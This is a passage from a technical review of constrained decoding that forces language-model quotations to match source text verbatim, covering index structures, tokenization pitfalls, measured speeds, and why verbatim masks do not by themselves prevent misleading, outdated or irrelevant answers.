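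With this compression, Xu and colleagues could index 46 terabytes of web text, but they kept the index on disk. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten bytes took as much as 0.4 seconds. That is quick for a search page, but a mask needs a look-up for every token of every partial text in the beam, so its index has to fit in memory.

### When the tokens don't line up

SEAL's index stores text as tokens, so each new token takes one search step, but it stores each document split into tokens in only one way. The mask therefore blocks "Warsaw" if the model splits it differently from the index. Models usually split words in the standard way, so this should seldom matter in ordinary prose.

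The beginning of a span is harder to handle because many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so "Warsaw" with a space and "Warsaw" without one are different tokens. If the model opens a quotation mark and continues without a space, an index that contains only the version with the space will block the word, even though a reader would see no difference.

The mask can also fail to turn on when a quotation starts. In CHyD, the system by Signé and colleagues, the mask turns on when the model writes an opening square bracket. Occasionally, the model wrote the bracket and the first letter of the quotation as one token, such as "[S". The program didn't recognise this token as an opening bracket, so the mask stayed off and the model wrote the quotation as free text. This is worse than a blocked word because the reader sees a bracketed quotation that nothing has checked. Closing brackets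 can merge with punctuation in the same way, so CHyD also accepts "]." and "]," as the end of a span.

Signé and colleagues propose adding special tokens to the vocabulary to mark where a span starts and stops. *RetroLLM* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this for a system that writes out evidence from Wikipedia before it answers. The model needs some training to learn the new tokens.

An index of single characters avoids the problem of different splits. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) build a prefix tree with one node per character and permit a token if its characters trace a path down from the current node. If the tree contains "Warsaw", then "W", "War" and "Warsaw" are all permitted at the start, and each leads to a different node. Testing every token at every node would take too long, so before decoding starts they run the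 Aho-Corasick algorithm over the tree to find and store the permitted tokens for each node. The algorithm finds all occurrences of many strings in a single pass.

Storing a list of permitted tokens for each node works for finite sets such as tool names or medical codes, but a mask that allows a span to start anywhere in Wikipedia would need lists for far too many nodes. The FM-indexes that Xu, Liu and colleagues built store bytes, so they don't depend on any tokenizer. But a mask based on one would have to test each token byte by byte, which takes several search steps per token.

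### Measured speed

On a standard set of 3,610 questions, SEAL took about 16 minutes on one GPU with a beam of five (0.27 seconds per question) and 35 minutes with a beam of fifteen (0.58 seconds per question). Bevilacqua and colleagues found that time rose in proportion to beam size and that the mask added little time. SEAL's model has only about 400 million parameters and writes at most ten tokens per string.

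RetroLLM uses a model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of the same size, 21 million passages. It has one FM-index for the whole corpus and a separate one for each of 3.2 million documents. It took 786 milliseconds per query, against 582 for plain retrieval-augmented generation. The extra 204 milliseconds cover more than applying the mask, because RetroLLM also runs a second model to rank passages and writes out its evidence, producing 297 tokens per query where plain retrieval produced 17. But its prompt contained only 18 tokens, against 902 for plain retrieval. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the additional output. More elaborate retrieval systems, which search repeatedly or check their own answers, took between 1.8 and 3.3 seconds.

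CHyD slowed down much more, even though a mask over a handful of passages should take even less computation. Signé and colleagues compared it with the same three models putting quotations in brackets without a mask. The ranges cover the three models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters.

| Test | Source text per question | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple choice | 5 tokens | 0.5 to 0.9 s | 0.5 to 0.8 s |
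| Aviation, one passage | 166 tokens | 0.6 to 0.7 s | 0.8 to 0.9 s |
| Aviation, five passages | the same passage and four others | 0.8 to 0.9 s | 4.2 to 4.4 s |
| Medical, long answers | 831 tokens | 1.6 to 2.5 s | 6.0 to 6.6 s |

Signé and colleagues write that the delay grows with the number of quotations, but the two aviation tests suggest that the amount of source text matters more. On the same questions, four more passages raise the time added by the mask from 0.2 or 0.3 seconds to about 3.5, at least a twelvefold increase for roughly five times the text. A well-built suffix tree grows only in proportion to the text, and compiled code can scan 831 tokens in well under a millisecond even without an index, so most of the delay probably comes from how the program builds its tree. For a few retrieved passages, a plain scan would very likely be faster.

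### Trees on graphics chips

Language models run on GPUs or similar accelerators, while the trees are usually stored in the main computer's memory. At every token, the accelerator has to send the partial texts to the main computer and wait for the mask. Moving an ordinary tree onto the accelerator doesn't help much, because following its branches requires reading scattered addresses, and these chips are fast only when they read long, contiguous blocks.

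Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, solved this for YouTube, where a model recommends a video by writing an eight-token identifier. Their program, STATIC, numbers the tree's nodes and flattens the tree into three arrays, with each node's branches stored side by side. One array gives the position where each node's branches begin, and the other two list the tokens on those branches and the nodes they lead to. To avoid decisions that would stall the chip, STATIC always reads as many entries as the node with the most branches at that level has, then discards the surplus. For the first two tokens, it uses a table of all possible pairs.

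In the test, the mask allowed only the roughly 20 million videos from the previous seven days. The model had 3 billion parameters and used a beam size of 70.

| Method | Time added per token | Always correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search in a sorted list, all tokens checked | 34.1 ms | yes |
| Tree in the main computer's memory | 31.3 ms | yes |
| Compact table of hashed prefixes | 12.3 ms | no, it let through 2.1% of invalid prefixes |
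| Binary search, only the 50 likeliest tokens checked | 1.56 ms | no, it can miss permitted tokens |
| STATIC | 0.033 ms | yes |

STATIC added 0.25% to the model's running time and needed about 90 MB of memory per million videos. These figures don't apply to prose. The video identifiers use a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so the table of token pairs has about 4 million entries, but for a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it would have 22.5 billion. The identifiers also have a fixed length and always start at the root of the tree, whereas a quotation can start anywhere in a source and be any length. STATIC would adapt more easily to a list of titles or short propositions than to every string in a library.

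Xu and Bouyarmane kept their tree on the CPU and reduced the work per token by computing the permitted tokens in advance. A look-up takes 0.65 microseconds, compared with 5.8 for XGrammar, a widely used program for constrained output. Preparing a list of 10,000 strings takes about 40 to 50 milliseconds, and the finished tree occupies less than a megabyte. The faster look-up hardly matters for a single user, since applying the mask to the logits takes about 31 microseconds with either program. It matters on a busy server, where the look-ups for all the simultaneous requests add up while the GPU waits. With 256 requests at once, their system completed 219 per second and XGrammar 7.5, though part of that gap comes from how the serving software connects to each program.

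### Updating the corpus

Adding a string to an ordinary prefix tree means adding a few nodes. Adding a document to a suffix array or an FM-index changes entries and row numbers throughout, because the document's suffixes are scattered across the sorted order. SEAL has to rebuild its index, which took about six hours on a single processor core. Bevilacqua and colleagues mention existing FM-indexes that can be updated in place as a possible extension.

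Parallel programs build the index much faster. Xu and colleagues indexed 8.7 GB of text in 324 seconds, compared with 5,847 seconds for the older software, and reduced peak memory from 75 GB to 24 GB. At that speed, an organization could rebuild an index of Wikipedia's size every night. Building the index still takes several times as much memory as using it.

A large collection can also be split into shards, each with its own index. New documents go into a new shard, and removing a document requires rebuilding only the shard that contains it. A token is permitted if any shard permits it, so the mask is as exact as with a single index, but the program has to search every shard at every step. Systems like CHyD, which index only the passages supplied with each question, have no permanent mask index to update, though a retriever that selects those passages has its own index.

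Changing the language model can also require rebuilding the index, because an index of tokens works only with the tokenizer that produced it. If the sources change, the mask is still based on the old text until the program rebuilds the index. For example, if a hospital corrects a dose in a guideline, the model can still quote the old dose, and the mask may block the new one.

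## What the mask guarantees about hallucination

In the title of their paper, Recski and colleagues promise "hallucination-free question answering" from a system that replies only with text copied from research papers. The thought behind such promises is that an answer made of the sources' own words can't contain anything the sources don't. To get from copied words to an answer that readers can trust, however, the argument needs four premises:

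1. Every constrained span is a verbatim match.
2. Each span means the same in the answer as in its source.
3. The source is correct and relevant to the question.
4. The answer claims nothing that its spans don't establish.

The mask guarantees only that the output matches text in the sources verbatim. Whether the other premises hold depends on the model, the documents and the rest of the system. Strictly speaking, an error copied faithfully from a source isn't a hallucination, but few people who ask for a hallucination-free system would be content with one that repeats such errors.

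### Are the quotations verbatim?

The proof that a constrained span is a verbatim match assumes that the mask is on whenever the model quotes. Signé and colleagues measured how often this holds in CHyD, their system for aircraft maintenance and similar work, where paraphrasing an instruction can invalidate a procedure.

The prompt instructs the model to put its evidence in square brackets and includes one or two examples. The opening bracket turns the mask on, and the exit token, "]", turns it off. The model can do this several times in one answer, quoting a different passage each time. If asked when the Space Race began, the model should write its own sentence with only "August 2, 1955" in brackets.

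Signé and colleagues used four sets of questions:

- **MedMCQA** has 2,816 medical multiple-choice questions. The text to quote from averages only five tokens, so it seems to be little more than the answer options.
- **MESAQA** has 2,999 medical questions with long reference answers in free prose.
- **QuoteSum** has 451 general questions whose reference answers join quotations from several Wikipedia passages.
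- **SEMAeroSQuAD** has 1,420 questions on aviation and space. Signé and colleagues took them from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading test, and had Gemini 2.5 write a sentence around each original answer.

For most of the results, the models received only the correct passages, so retrieval errors did not affect them. The exception is a second run of the aviation questions, which added four distractor passages to the correct one. The three models were small and open: Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion).

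The most informative comparison is with the SEMQA format, which *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) introduced along with the QuoteSum questions. Answers in this format put the facts in marked quotations and join them with free text. With SEMQA, the models got the same bracket instruction as in CHyD but no mask, so the difference between the two methods shows the mask's effect.

NEST, the other main baseline, pulls the model towards the sources without forcing it to copy them. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, explain, it compares the model's internal state at each step with the states that the same model produces at every position in the retrieved passages. The tokens that follow the most similar positions get probabilities of their own, and NEST mixes these with the model's:

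p = λ × p(model) + (1 − λ) × p(sources)

The weight λ is higher when no position in the passages stands out as a good match. Suppose the model alone gives "1931" a probability of 0.6 and "1932" 0.4, while the sources support only "1932". If λ is 0.5, "1932" leads by 0.7 to 0.3, but if λ is 0.9, "1931" leads by 0.54 to 0.46.

When the match is good enough, NEST also proposes the tokens that come next in the source and accepts each one with this probability:

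min(1, p(token) / (γ × p(likeliest token)))

In the main experiments γ was 0.05, so NEST always kept a proposed token that was at least a twentieth as likely as the most likely one. At the first rejection, NEST drops the rest of the proposal and picks a token from the mixed probabilities. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues on factual questions and biographies, 33.2% to 95.5% of the output tokens came from the corpus, depending on the model and settings. The copied runs averaged 3.0 to 27.9 tokens.

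Signé and colleagues counted how many of the quoted or copied spans occur word for word in the supplied passages. The ranges cover the three models.

| Test | SEMQA (no mask) | NEST | CHyD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple choice | 62.8 to 96.4% | 72.1 to 97.9% | 98.1 to 100% |
| Medical, long answers | 37.1 to 79.5% | 97.2 to 99.8% | 99.2 to 100% |
| General, several passages | 79.3 to 93.9% | 97.7 to 99.0% | 98.4 to 100% |
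| Aviation, one passage | 76.3 to 96.2% | 98.3 to 99.5% | 98.3 to 100% |
| Aviation, five passages | 74.7 to 94.1% | 97.6 to 99.4% | 98.6 to 100% |

Without a mask, the worst case was Mistral-Nemo on the long medical answers, where nearly two out of three bracketed "quotations" were not in the source. Some alterations made without a mask are small. For example, where a passage about air traffic controllers had the word "anyone", Qwen3 put "anyone in the general public" in brackets. With the mask on, it quoted "anyone".

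Signé and colleagues attribute CHyD's remaining failures to merged tokens such as "[S", which leave the mask off. Nearly all of these failures came from Mistral-Nemo, which failed on 0.8 to 1.9% of its quotations. The other two models failed on at most 0.2%.

The score covers only text in brackets, though, and Signé and colleagues acknowledge that a model may skip the opening bracket or write it too late. If the model states a torque setting outside brackets, the mask doesn't check the number and the score doesn't change.

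Larger models hardly need a mask to copy accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them, without a mask, to attach a verbatim quotation to every clinical claim. Allowing for small differences in formatting, all 1,065 quotations by Claude Opus 5 and all 682 by Gemini 3.8 Flash were in the cited section, compared with 69.0% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66.2% of those by GPT-4.1 mini. A mask would therefore greatly improve the quotations of small models, but for the best models it would mainly add a guarantee.

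### Are they the right quotations?

Signé and colleagues also compared the quotations with reference answers. Exact match counts a quotation only if it is identical to the reference, so "117 aircraft" scores nothing when the reference is "117". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. These are the averages over the four sets, without the distractors:

| Model | Exact match, SEMQA | Exact match, CHyD | F1, SEMQA | F1, CHyD |
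|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32.8% | 32.6% | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.1% | 28.4% | 47.5 | 47.3 |

The mask made almost every quotation verbatim but hardly changed how often the models quoted the right thing. The clearest gains were on the medical multiple-choice questions, where exact match rose from 30.9% to 41.5% for Mistral-Nemo and from 33.4% to 37.9% for Llama, though it fell slightly for Qwen3. The mask probably helps there because the model has to reproduce the exact wording of a short option. On the long medical answers, F1 fell by 3 to 6 points for all three models. The reference answers for those questions are paraphrases, so an altered quotation can resemble them more closely than an exact one.

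Mistral-Nemo's results with distractors show most clearly that a model can quote verbatim and still choose the wrong passage. Adding four distractors to the correct passage lowered CHyD's exact match from 36.8% to 26.0% and its F1 from 54.1 to 39.0, while the share of verbatim quotations rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.6%. The mask allows copying from a distractor just as it does from the correct passage. Without the mask, the same model's scores fell less, from 36.9% to 29.9% in exact match and from 61.8 to 51.6 in F1. CHyD's exact match also fell less with the other two models, by 2.0 points for Qwen3 and 3.6 for Llama.

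The answers scored about the same overall with the mask as without it. ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer follows the wording of the reference, averaged 0.445 with CHyD and 0.447 with SEMQA for Llama. It rose by about 0.01 for Mistral-Nemo and fell by as much for Qwen3. No human readers rated the answers, which Signé and colleagues regard as a gap.

NEST's exact match averaged between 4% and 9.5%, well below CHyD's, even though most of what it copied was verbatim. NEST copies text to speed up generation, so the copied spans need not contain the evidence. One question asked how many aircraft had flown without meeting safety rules. The correct answer was 117, but NEST wrote "11 aircraft". The spans it copied in that answer included one of the two digits and the word "to".

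The fourth system in the comparison, a small DistilBERT model, marks where an answer starts and ends in the source instead of generating text. It beat every language model on the aviation questions, with an exact match of 66.2%, but got only 2.2% on the medical multiple-choice questions. Its developers trained it on an earlier version of SQuAD, which shares questions with SQuAD 2.0, so its lead on aviation may partly reflect familiarity. On the medical questions, copying an option is easy, but the model has to know which one is right.

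Signé and colleagues distinguish extractive faithfulness, which means that the bracketed text comes from the source, from reasoning faithfulness, which concerns the decision about which text to quote. CHyD guarantees only the first. The language model still decides what to quote, and Signé and colleagues leave the logical link between the question and the quotation to future research.

### Words cut from their context

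Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "This syrup is not safe for children." A span can start at any token in the corpus, so the mask allows the model to output "safe for children" and close the span. The span matches the leaflet verbatim but reverses its meaning. Ending a span early can also change the meaning, for instance if the model stops after "children" in "This syrup is safe for children over twelve."

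The obvious repair is to allow only complete sentences. *Grounding Language Model with Chunking-Free In-Context Retrieval* (2024) describes a system, CFIC, that does this. The model first scores the opening words of each sentence in a document by averaging the log probabilities of their tokens, so that longer openings aren't at a disadvantage. CFIC keeps the few best openings and, for each one, finds the later sentence end where the model gives the end marker the highest probability. It saves time by skipping the tokens in between. Every extract therefore consists of complete, consecutive sentences.

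The drawback is that the model can no longer quote just a date or a dose within a sentence of its own, and readers have to find the relevant words in a sentence that may be very long. A complete sentence can also still mislead when it is quoted without its context. For example, if "This syrup is safe for children." is the first line under the leaflet's heading "Common myths", the line passes the check even though the leaflet presents it as false.

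Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copied text misleads. They collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles by copying sentences or parts of sentences in their original order. Human readers found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar reference has no clear referent | 15.4% |
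| A linking word or sentence fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| A reference points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A linking word or fragment creates a false connection | 1.1% |

One article reported that most people who try to climb Everest never reach the top, but leave thousands of pounds of trash. The next sentence began "That's why" and announced an Indian army expedition to clean it up. A summary consisted of two complete sentences copied exactly from the article, but it left out the sentences about the trash, so the army seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

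The 30.3% includes many summaries that were merely unclear. At most 5% contained a wrong reference or a false connection. The systems are also old, and a current language model would probably choose its sentences better. But an unclear reference can do more harm in question answering than in a summary, because readers will take the missing name from the question. Suppose someone asks when Irène Curie won a Nobel Prize, and the system quotes "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." The sentence is about her mother, Marie, but the reader can't tell that from the quotation.

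One fix is to restore the missing name. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) presents DER-RAG, which labels each retrieved sentence with the subject of its passage before giving it to the language model. Removing the labels made the results worse on all three test sets. The same label next to a quotation would help a human reader, but it can be wrong. In a biography of Marie Curie, a sentence that begins with "He" may be about Pierre, and a label with Marie's name would mislead the reader. The mask can't prevent this error because the label isn't part of the quotation. Storing rewritten propositions instead of the original sentences also restores the names, but the rewriting can introduce errors like the one about the "21 Guns" video.

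Longer quotations also help. Of the 16 systems that Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested, the one with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article, which keeps neighbouring sentences together. But longer quotations also give readers more text, much of it irrelevant to their question.

### Outdated, unreliable and irrelevant sources

A hospital's corpus might contain a 2019 leaflet with the sentence "The maximum dose is four tablets a day" and a 2026 replacement that changes "four" to "three". After "The maximum dose is", the mask permits both words, because the index records which words follow one another, not which document is current. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem in clinical guidelines, where a quotation can fully support a claim that newer evidence has overturned.

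The hospital can delete old documents or limit the mask to the latest version of each. Someone then has to track the versions, and the system can no longer answer questions about earlier advice, such as what dose a patient would have received in 2020. A new version may also replace only part of the old one, so deleting the old document removes advice that still holds.

Even a current and accurate page can support a false answer. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both questions are from TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. Human raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on this set plausible and supported by their quotations. But when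 raters compared the answers alone with trusted reference answers, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The underlying model, which gave no quotations, scored 21.2%.

Menick and colleagues see a problem in the format itself. If no document states that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, a model has nothing to quote in support of the truthful answer, but it can quote the slogan in support of the false one. They also note that a system can quote a single striking study and leave out several that failed to replicate it. A list of approved sources would exclude some of the bad material, but they doubt that any list could cover every subject, and even Wikipedia contains errors. TruthfulQA is deliberately hard and GopherCite dates from 2022, so today's models would surely make fewer of these mistakes, but the mask would do nothing to prevent them.

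The mask does not guarantee that a span is relevant to the question, and this problem is worst for very short spans. Suppose someone asks whether a syrup is safe during pregnancy, and the model outputs "Yes" as a complete span. The mask allows this because the word occurs in the corpus, even if it was a reply to a question about whether the syrup contains sugar.

A minimum length rules out such spans. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) presents FullCite, a system that follows every claim with a document number and a quotation of 20 to 512 characters. One version of FullCite uses a mask. The minimum also excludes good short answers, such as "August 2, 1955" (14 characters) and "117" (three), so the model would have to quote some of the words around them.

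FullCite's strict format also leaves some questions unanswered. If the masked version fails to produce a valid answer, it retries up to three times, raising the temperature by 0.5 each time, and then declines to answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, all attempts failed about 40% of the time. Yeginbergen and colleagues suspect that many of the documents don't state the answer explicitly, so the minimum length is probably not the main cause.

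Longer quotations aren't necessarily relevant, either. With the mask, FullCite's quotations scored an F1 of only 17 to 55 against the annotated evidence, depending on the model and the test. On biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of FullCite's citations pointed to one of the first two, which suggests that the models made too little use of the rest. Recski and colleagues tested extractors that return only real text from research papers. Their best extractor, a small model trained to mark relevant words, reached an F1 of 53.6 against the choices of human experts, and the best language model reached 48.7.

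### Free text around a true quotation

Suppose an answer reads: "The bridge was the longest in the county when it was built. According to the leaflet, 'The bridge opened in 1932.'" The quotation is exact, relevant and correct, but it doesn't support the first sentence, which is free text.

Even a single word of free text can add a claim. If one passage contains "the ferry sank in 1931" and another "the bridge opened in 1932", a model can join the two quotations with "so". The answer then claims that the sinking led to the bridge, although neither passage mentions a connection. In SEMQA, the free text is supposed to connect facts without adding any, but models don't reliably follow this rule. In one example from Schuster and colleagues, a model lists the actors who have played the Beast in versions of *Beauty and the Beast*. It quotes their names but writes the years of the productions in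 free text. The years are correct, but the model could have copied them from the sources.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured this gap in their clinical test. For each claim with a verbatim quotation, another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. DeepSeek then searched the guideline sections that each model had read for evidence that the quotations had left out. The results for six of the fourteen models, as shares of all their claims, were:

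| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by its quotation | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A mask could help Haiku, which often quoted inaccurately, but not Opus 5, whose quotations were already verbatim. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation recommended discussing the aspirin but didn't give a starting week. When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, every model had usually added a detail like this. Less often, a model had turned a cautious recommendation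 into a firm one or extended advice for one group of patients to everybody.

The search found evidence elsewhere in the guidelines for most of the details that Opus 5's quotations did not support, so most of those details were not hallucinations. The model had read the text it needed but did not quote enough of it. Its claims were also longer than GPT-5.4's, so each quotation had to support more, but Opus 5 did worse even on claims of similar length. A doctor who reads only the claim and the quotation cannot tell a detail that appears elsewhere in the guideline from an invented one.

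When Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to require that the quotations support every point, most models improved, but a gap remained. More complete quotations also take longer to read. Another approach is to make it easier for readers to check answers themselves. In a study by Schuster and colleagues, people judged SEMQA answers more correct than paraphrased answers with ordinary citations, and rated them in less than half the time per word. The clearly marked quotations showed readers where to look.

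A designer can also restrict the free text, for instance to a fixed list of connecting phrases that excludes words such as "so" and "because". The answers then become stilted, and the model can no longer explain how one fact relates to another. Removing free text altogether eliminates unsupported commentary, but it limits the system to answers that the documents contain word for word.

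## Why masking one token at a time can lead to the wrong passage

The mask permits a token if any document continues the span with it, regardless of the probability the model assigns to the text that follows. A span can therefore begin with text relevant to the question and then reach a point where the only permitted tokens belong to a passage about something else.

### Two openings from one leaflet

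Suppose the corpus is a leaflet with the text "The bridge opened in 1932. It replaced a ferry." Someone asks when the bridge opened. The model begins its span with "It" with probability 0.6 and "The" with probability 0.4. After "It", it would write "opened in 1932" with probability 0.9 and "replaced a ferry" with probability 0.1. After "The", it always writes "bridge opened in 1932".

Both openings occur in the leaflet, so the mask permits both and their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. But only "replaced" follows "It" in the leaflet, so the mask blocks "opened" and the model has to write about the ferry.

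| Span | No mask | Token mask | Correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| It replaced a ferry. | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The last column is what would remain if the model wrote freely many times and a program threw away every span that isn't in the leaflet. Free spans match the leaflet 46% of the time, and dividing 0.06 and 0.40 by 0.46 gives 0.13 and 0.87. To get the same result one token at a time, the program would have to weight each token by its prospects:

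p*ᵥ = pᵥhᵥ / Σᵤ pᵤhᵤ

Here hᵥ is the probability that the model, writing without the mask after token v, would finish the span with a verbatim match. It is 0.1 for "It" and 1 for "The". Masking has the same effect as setting every nonzero h to 1. Computing the true values requires adding up the probabilities of all matching continuations, and a large corpus has too many for this to be practical.

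The distortion also has a simple form for whole spans. If Zₜ is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at step t, the mask gives a span the probability

P(span) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

For the ferry sentence, Z is 0.1 at the second step, so the sentence's probability rises tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.60. The more probability the mask removes on the way to a span, the more it inflates that span's probability, whereas correct conditioning divides every span's probability by the same number.

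*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a shop. A customer wants soccer shoes, and the product list includes "used soccer shoes" and "soccer gloves" but not "soccer shoes". When the model starts with "soccer", the mask blocks "shoes". As a result, the model recommends the gloves 60% of the time, although it originally gave the used shoes more than five times the probability of the gloves.

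Ye and colleagues measure the distortion by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the bridge example it is 0.48. They prove that for any share b of the model's unconstrained output that falls outside the permitted set, there is some model and some set for which the divergence is at least proportional to ln(1/(1 − b)). The theorem covers only the worst case, although they call the bias universal. If every opening lost the same share of its continuations, the mask would cause no distortion.

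The divergence also can't exceed ln(1/(1 − b)), because the mask never lowers the probability of a permitted span. If 99% of the spans a model would write without the mask are in the corpus anyway, this limit is 0.01, which is negligible. A strong model quoting from passages in its prompt, as Claude Opus 5 did with the clinical guidelines, is close to this case. The distortion matters most when the corpus is a whole library and the model has no documents to read, because almost nothing it would write without the mask is then in the corpus.

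### Sampling and beam search

In the bridge example, setting the probabilities of disallowed tokens to zero gives a different distribution from the one in the RICHES formula, although Jain and colleagues say this step is enough to sample from the formula's distribution. The formula keeps the model's probabilities for whole outputs and divides them all by one constant, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. Zeroing the blocked tokens and sampling from what remains gives 0.60 and 0.40.

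RICHES avoids this problem because its beam search uses unrescaled probabilities. With a beam of two, it keeps both openings, and the finished spans score 0.06 and 0.40. These scores are the formula's probabilities before division by the constant, so they rank the spans correctly. If RICHES rescaled at each step, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.40, and the ferry sentence would rank first even though the right sentence was still in the beam. This is probably why De Cao and colleagues got better results without rescaling.

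Correct scores at the end help only if the right span is still in the beam. Suppose the model had three openings for the bridge question, "It" at 0.40, "This" at 0.35 and "The" at 0.25, and only "The" led to the date in the leaflet. A beam of two would drop "The" at the first step, an error called false pruning. At the second step "It" and "This" would both lose most of their probability, but beam search can't bring "The" back. In Wikipedia, almost any word can open a span, so the beam has only five or ten places for thousands of openings.

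### Errors that remain with a perfect model

A better model would give the right opening a higher score more often. In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematically whether the problem would disappear as models improve. They studied generative retrieval, in which a model finds a document by writing its identifier under a mask, as GENRE does with page titles.

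They imagine a collection of all possible documents, each a sequence of m tokens from a vocabulary of k. A perfect model knows exactly how relevant each of these is to a query. The real corpus is a random sample, in which each possible document appears with probability p, and the mask limits the model to that sample. To choose the first token, the model adds up the relevance of every possible document that begins with it, including all those that aren't in the corpus. The right choice would count only the documents that are. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large vocabulary, the divergence between the two is at least about

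0.05 × A / p

A measures how concentrated the relevance is among documents that share a first token. For each first token, the sum of the squares of these documents' shares of the relevance is 1 if one document has all of it, and 1/n if n documents share it equally. A is an average of this sum over first tokens. If n documents share the relevance equally, p/A is the average number of them that are in the corpus, and the bound is 0.05 divided by that number.

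The 0.05 comes from chance differences between groups. About 16% of the first tokens have at least one standard deviation more relevance in the corpus than average. The model assigns probabilities without information about which documents are missing, so it gives these tokens too little probability. A standard inequality then converts 0.16 into 2 × 0.16², or about 0.05.

With evenly spread relevance and one document per first token, the bound is 0.05, about the gap between a 50:50 choice and a 35:65 one. With a hundred documents per first token it drops to 0.0005. Those are small errors, but concentrated relevance makes them much larger. In simulations with a vocabulary of 1,024 and three-token identifiers, the divergence was about 0.19 for the most even spread and about 6 when single documents dominated. If one first token led to everything relevant, a divergence of 6 would mean that the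 model gave it a chance of 1 in 400. (The formula itself no longer applies in such extreme cases.)

Wu and colleagues' second result concerns beam search without the mask. The score of an opening is the total probability of everything that could follow it, so an opening with millions of slightly relevant documents can outrank one with a single excellent document. In their model, the relevant documents are few and scattered among the openings. Beam search then almost certainly ranks an opening with a relevant document first (perfect top-1 precision). But if it keeps as many openings as there are relevant documents, it retains at most about half of the openings it needs (poor top-k recall).

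In one of the simulations, each opening led to about 34 million documents. Irrelevant documents scored at most 2.7, and relevant ones scored about 5,400. But the scores of the irrelevant documents under one opening added up to about 39 million, and these totals typically differed by about 5,000 between openings by chance. A relevant document therefore changed an opening's total by about as much as chance did, which made it hard to detect.

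Wu and colleagues set the relevant documents' scores to about the same size as this noise, and they acknowledge that the result depends on this choice. When they made the relevant documents stand out more, recall quickly rose to 100%. So they also tested real queries on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, using identifiers whose first token had 256 possible values. An existing ranking model, SLIM++, supplied the relevance scores, and the top 50 passages for each query counted as relevant.

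| Queries | Top-ranked first token leads to a relevant passage | Relevant first tokens kept among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 (43 queries) | 69.8% | 53.7% |
| TREC 2020 (54 queries) | 75.9% | 63.3% |
| MS MARCO development set (about 7,000) | 90.5% | 67.5% |

The top choice was often wrong, and recall was lower in every case, as the theory predicts. This suggests that, in question answering, a mask with beam search will do worst on questions that need several passages. The mask had a milder effect on the same collection. The error fell quickly as the randomly sampled corpus grew, but it was much higher when the sample favoured relevant passages.

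These numbers don't apply directly to a mask over ordinary text. Wu and colleagues note that if documents' own words served as identifiers, the corpus would contain almost none of the possible documents, so p would approach zero and the error would become large. But real sentences aren't a random sample of possible ones. People tend to write likely sentences, and a language model has learned from similar text, so the openings it chooses should have likely continuations in the corpus more often than the theory assumes. The theory also treats the mask and beam search separately, and nobody has shown how the two errors combine. The theory's most useful practical point is that the mask's error comes from a mismatch between the model and the corpus. A model trained on the corpus would learn which continuations exist, and this error would not arise.

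### RetroLLM

Li and colleagues, who built RetroLLM, provide the clearest measurements of false pruning in question answering. They first tried the obvious method of letting the model write evidence under a mask over all of Wikipedia and then answer in free text. This method kept five partial texts and penalized near-copies among them.

When the model was asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, its top-ranked evidence began "in 1901, the first year of play for the American League". The year was right for the Nobel Prize, but in Wikipedia those words come from an article about baseball. The passage also mentioned a batting record, and the model answered "Roger Maris". Another of the five passages began with "the first physics", which led to a school laboratory in Denmark and the answer "1903".

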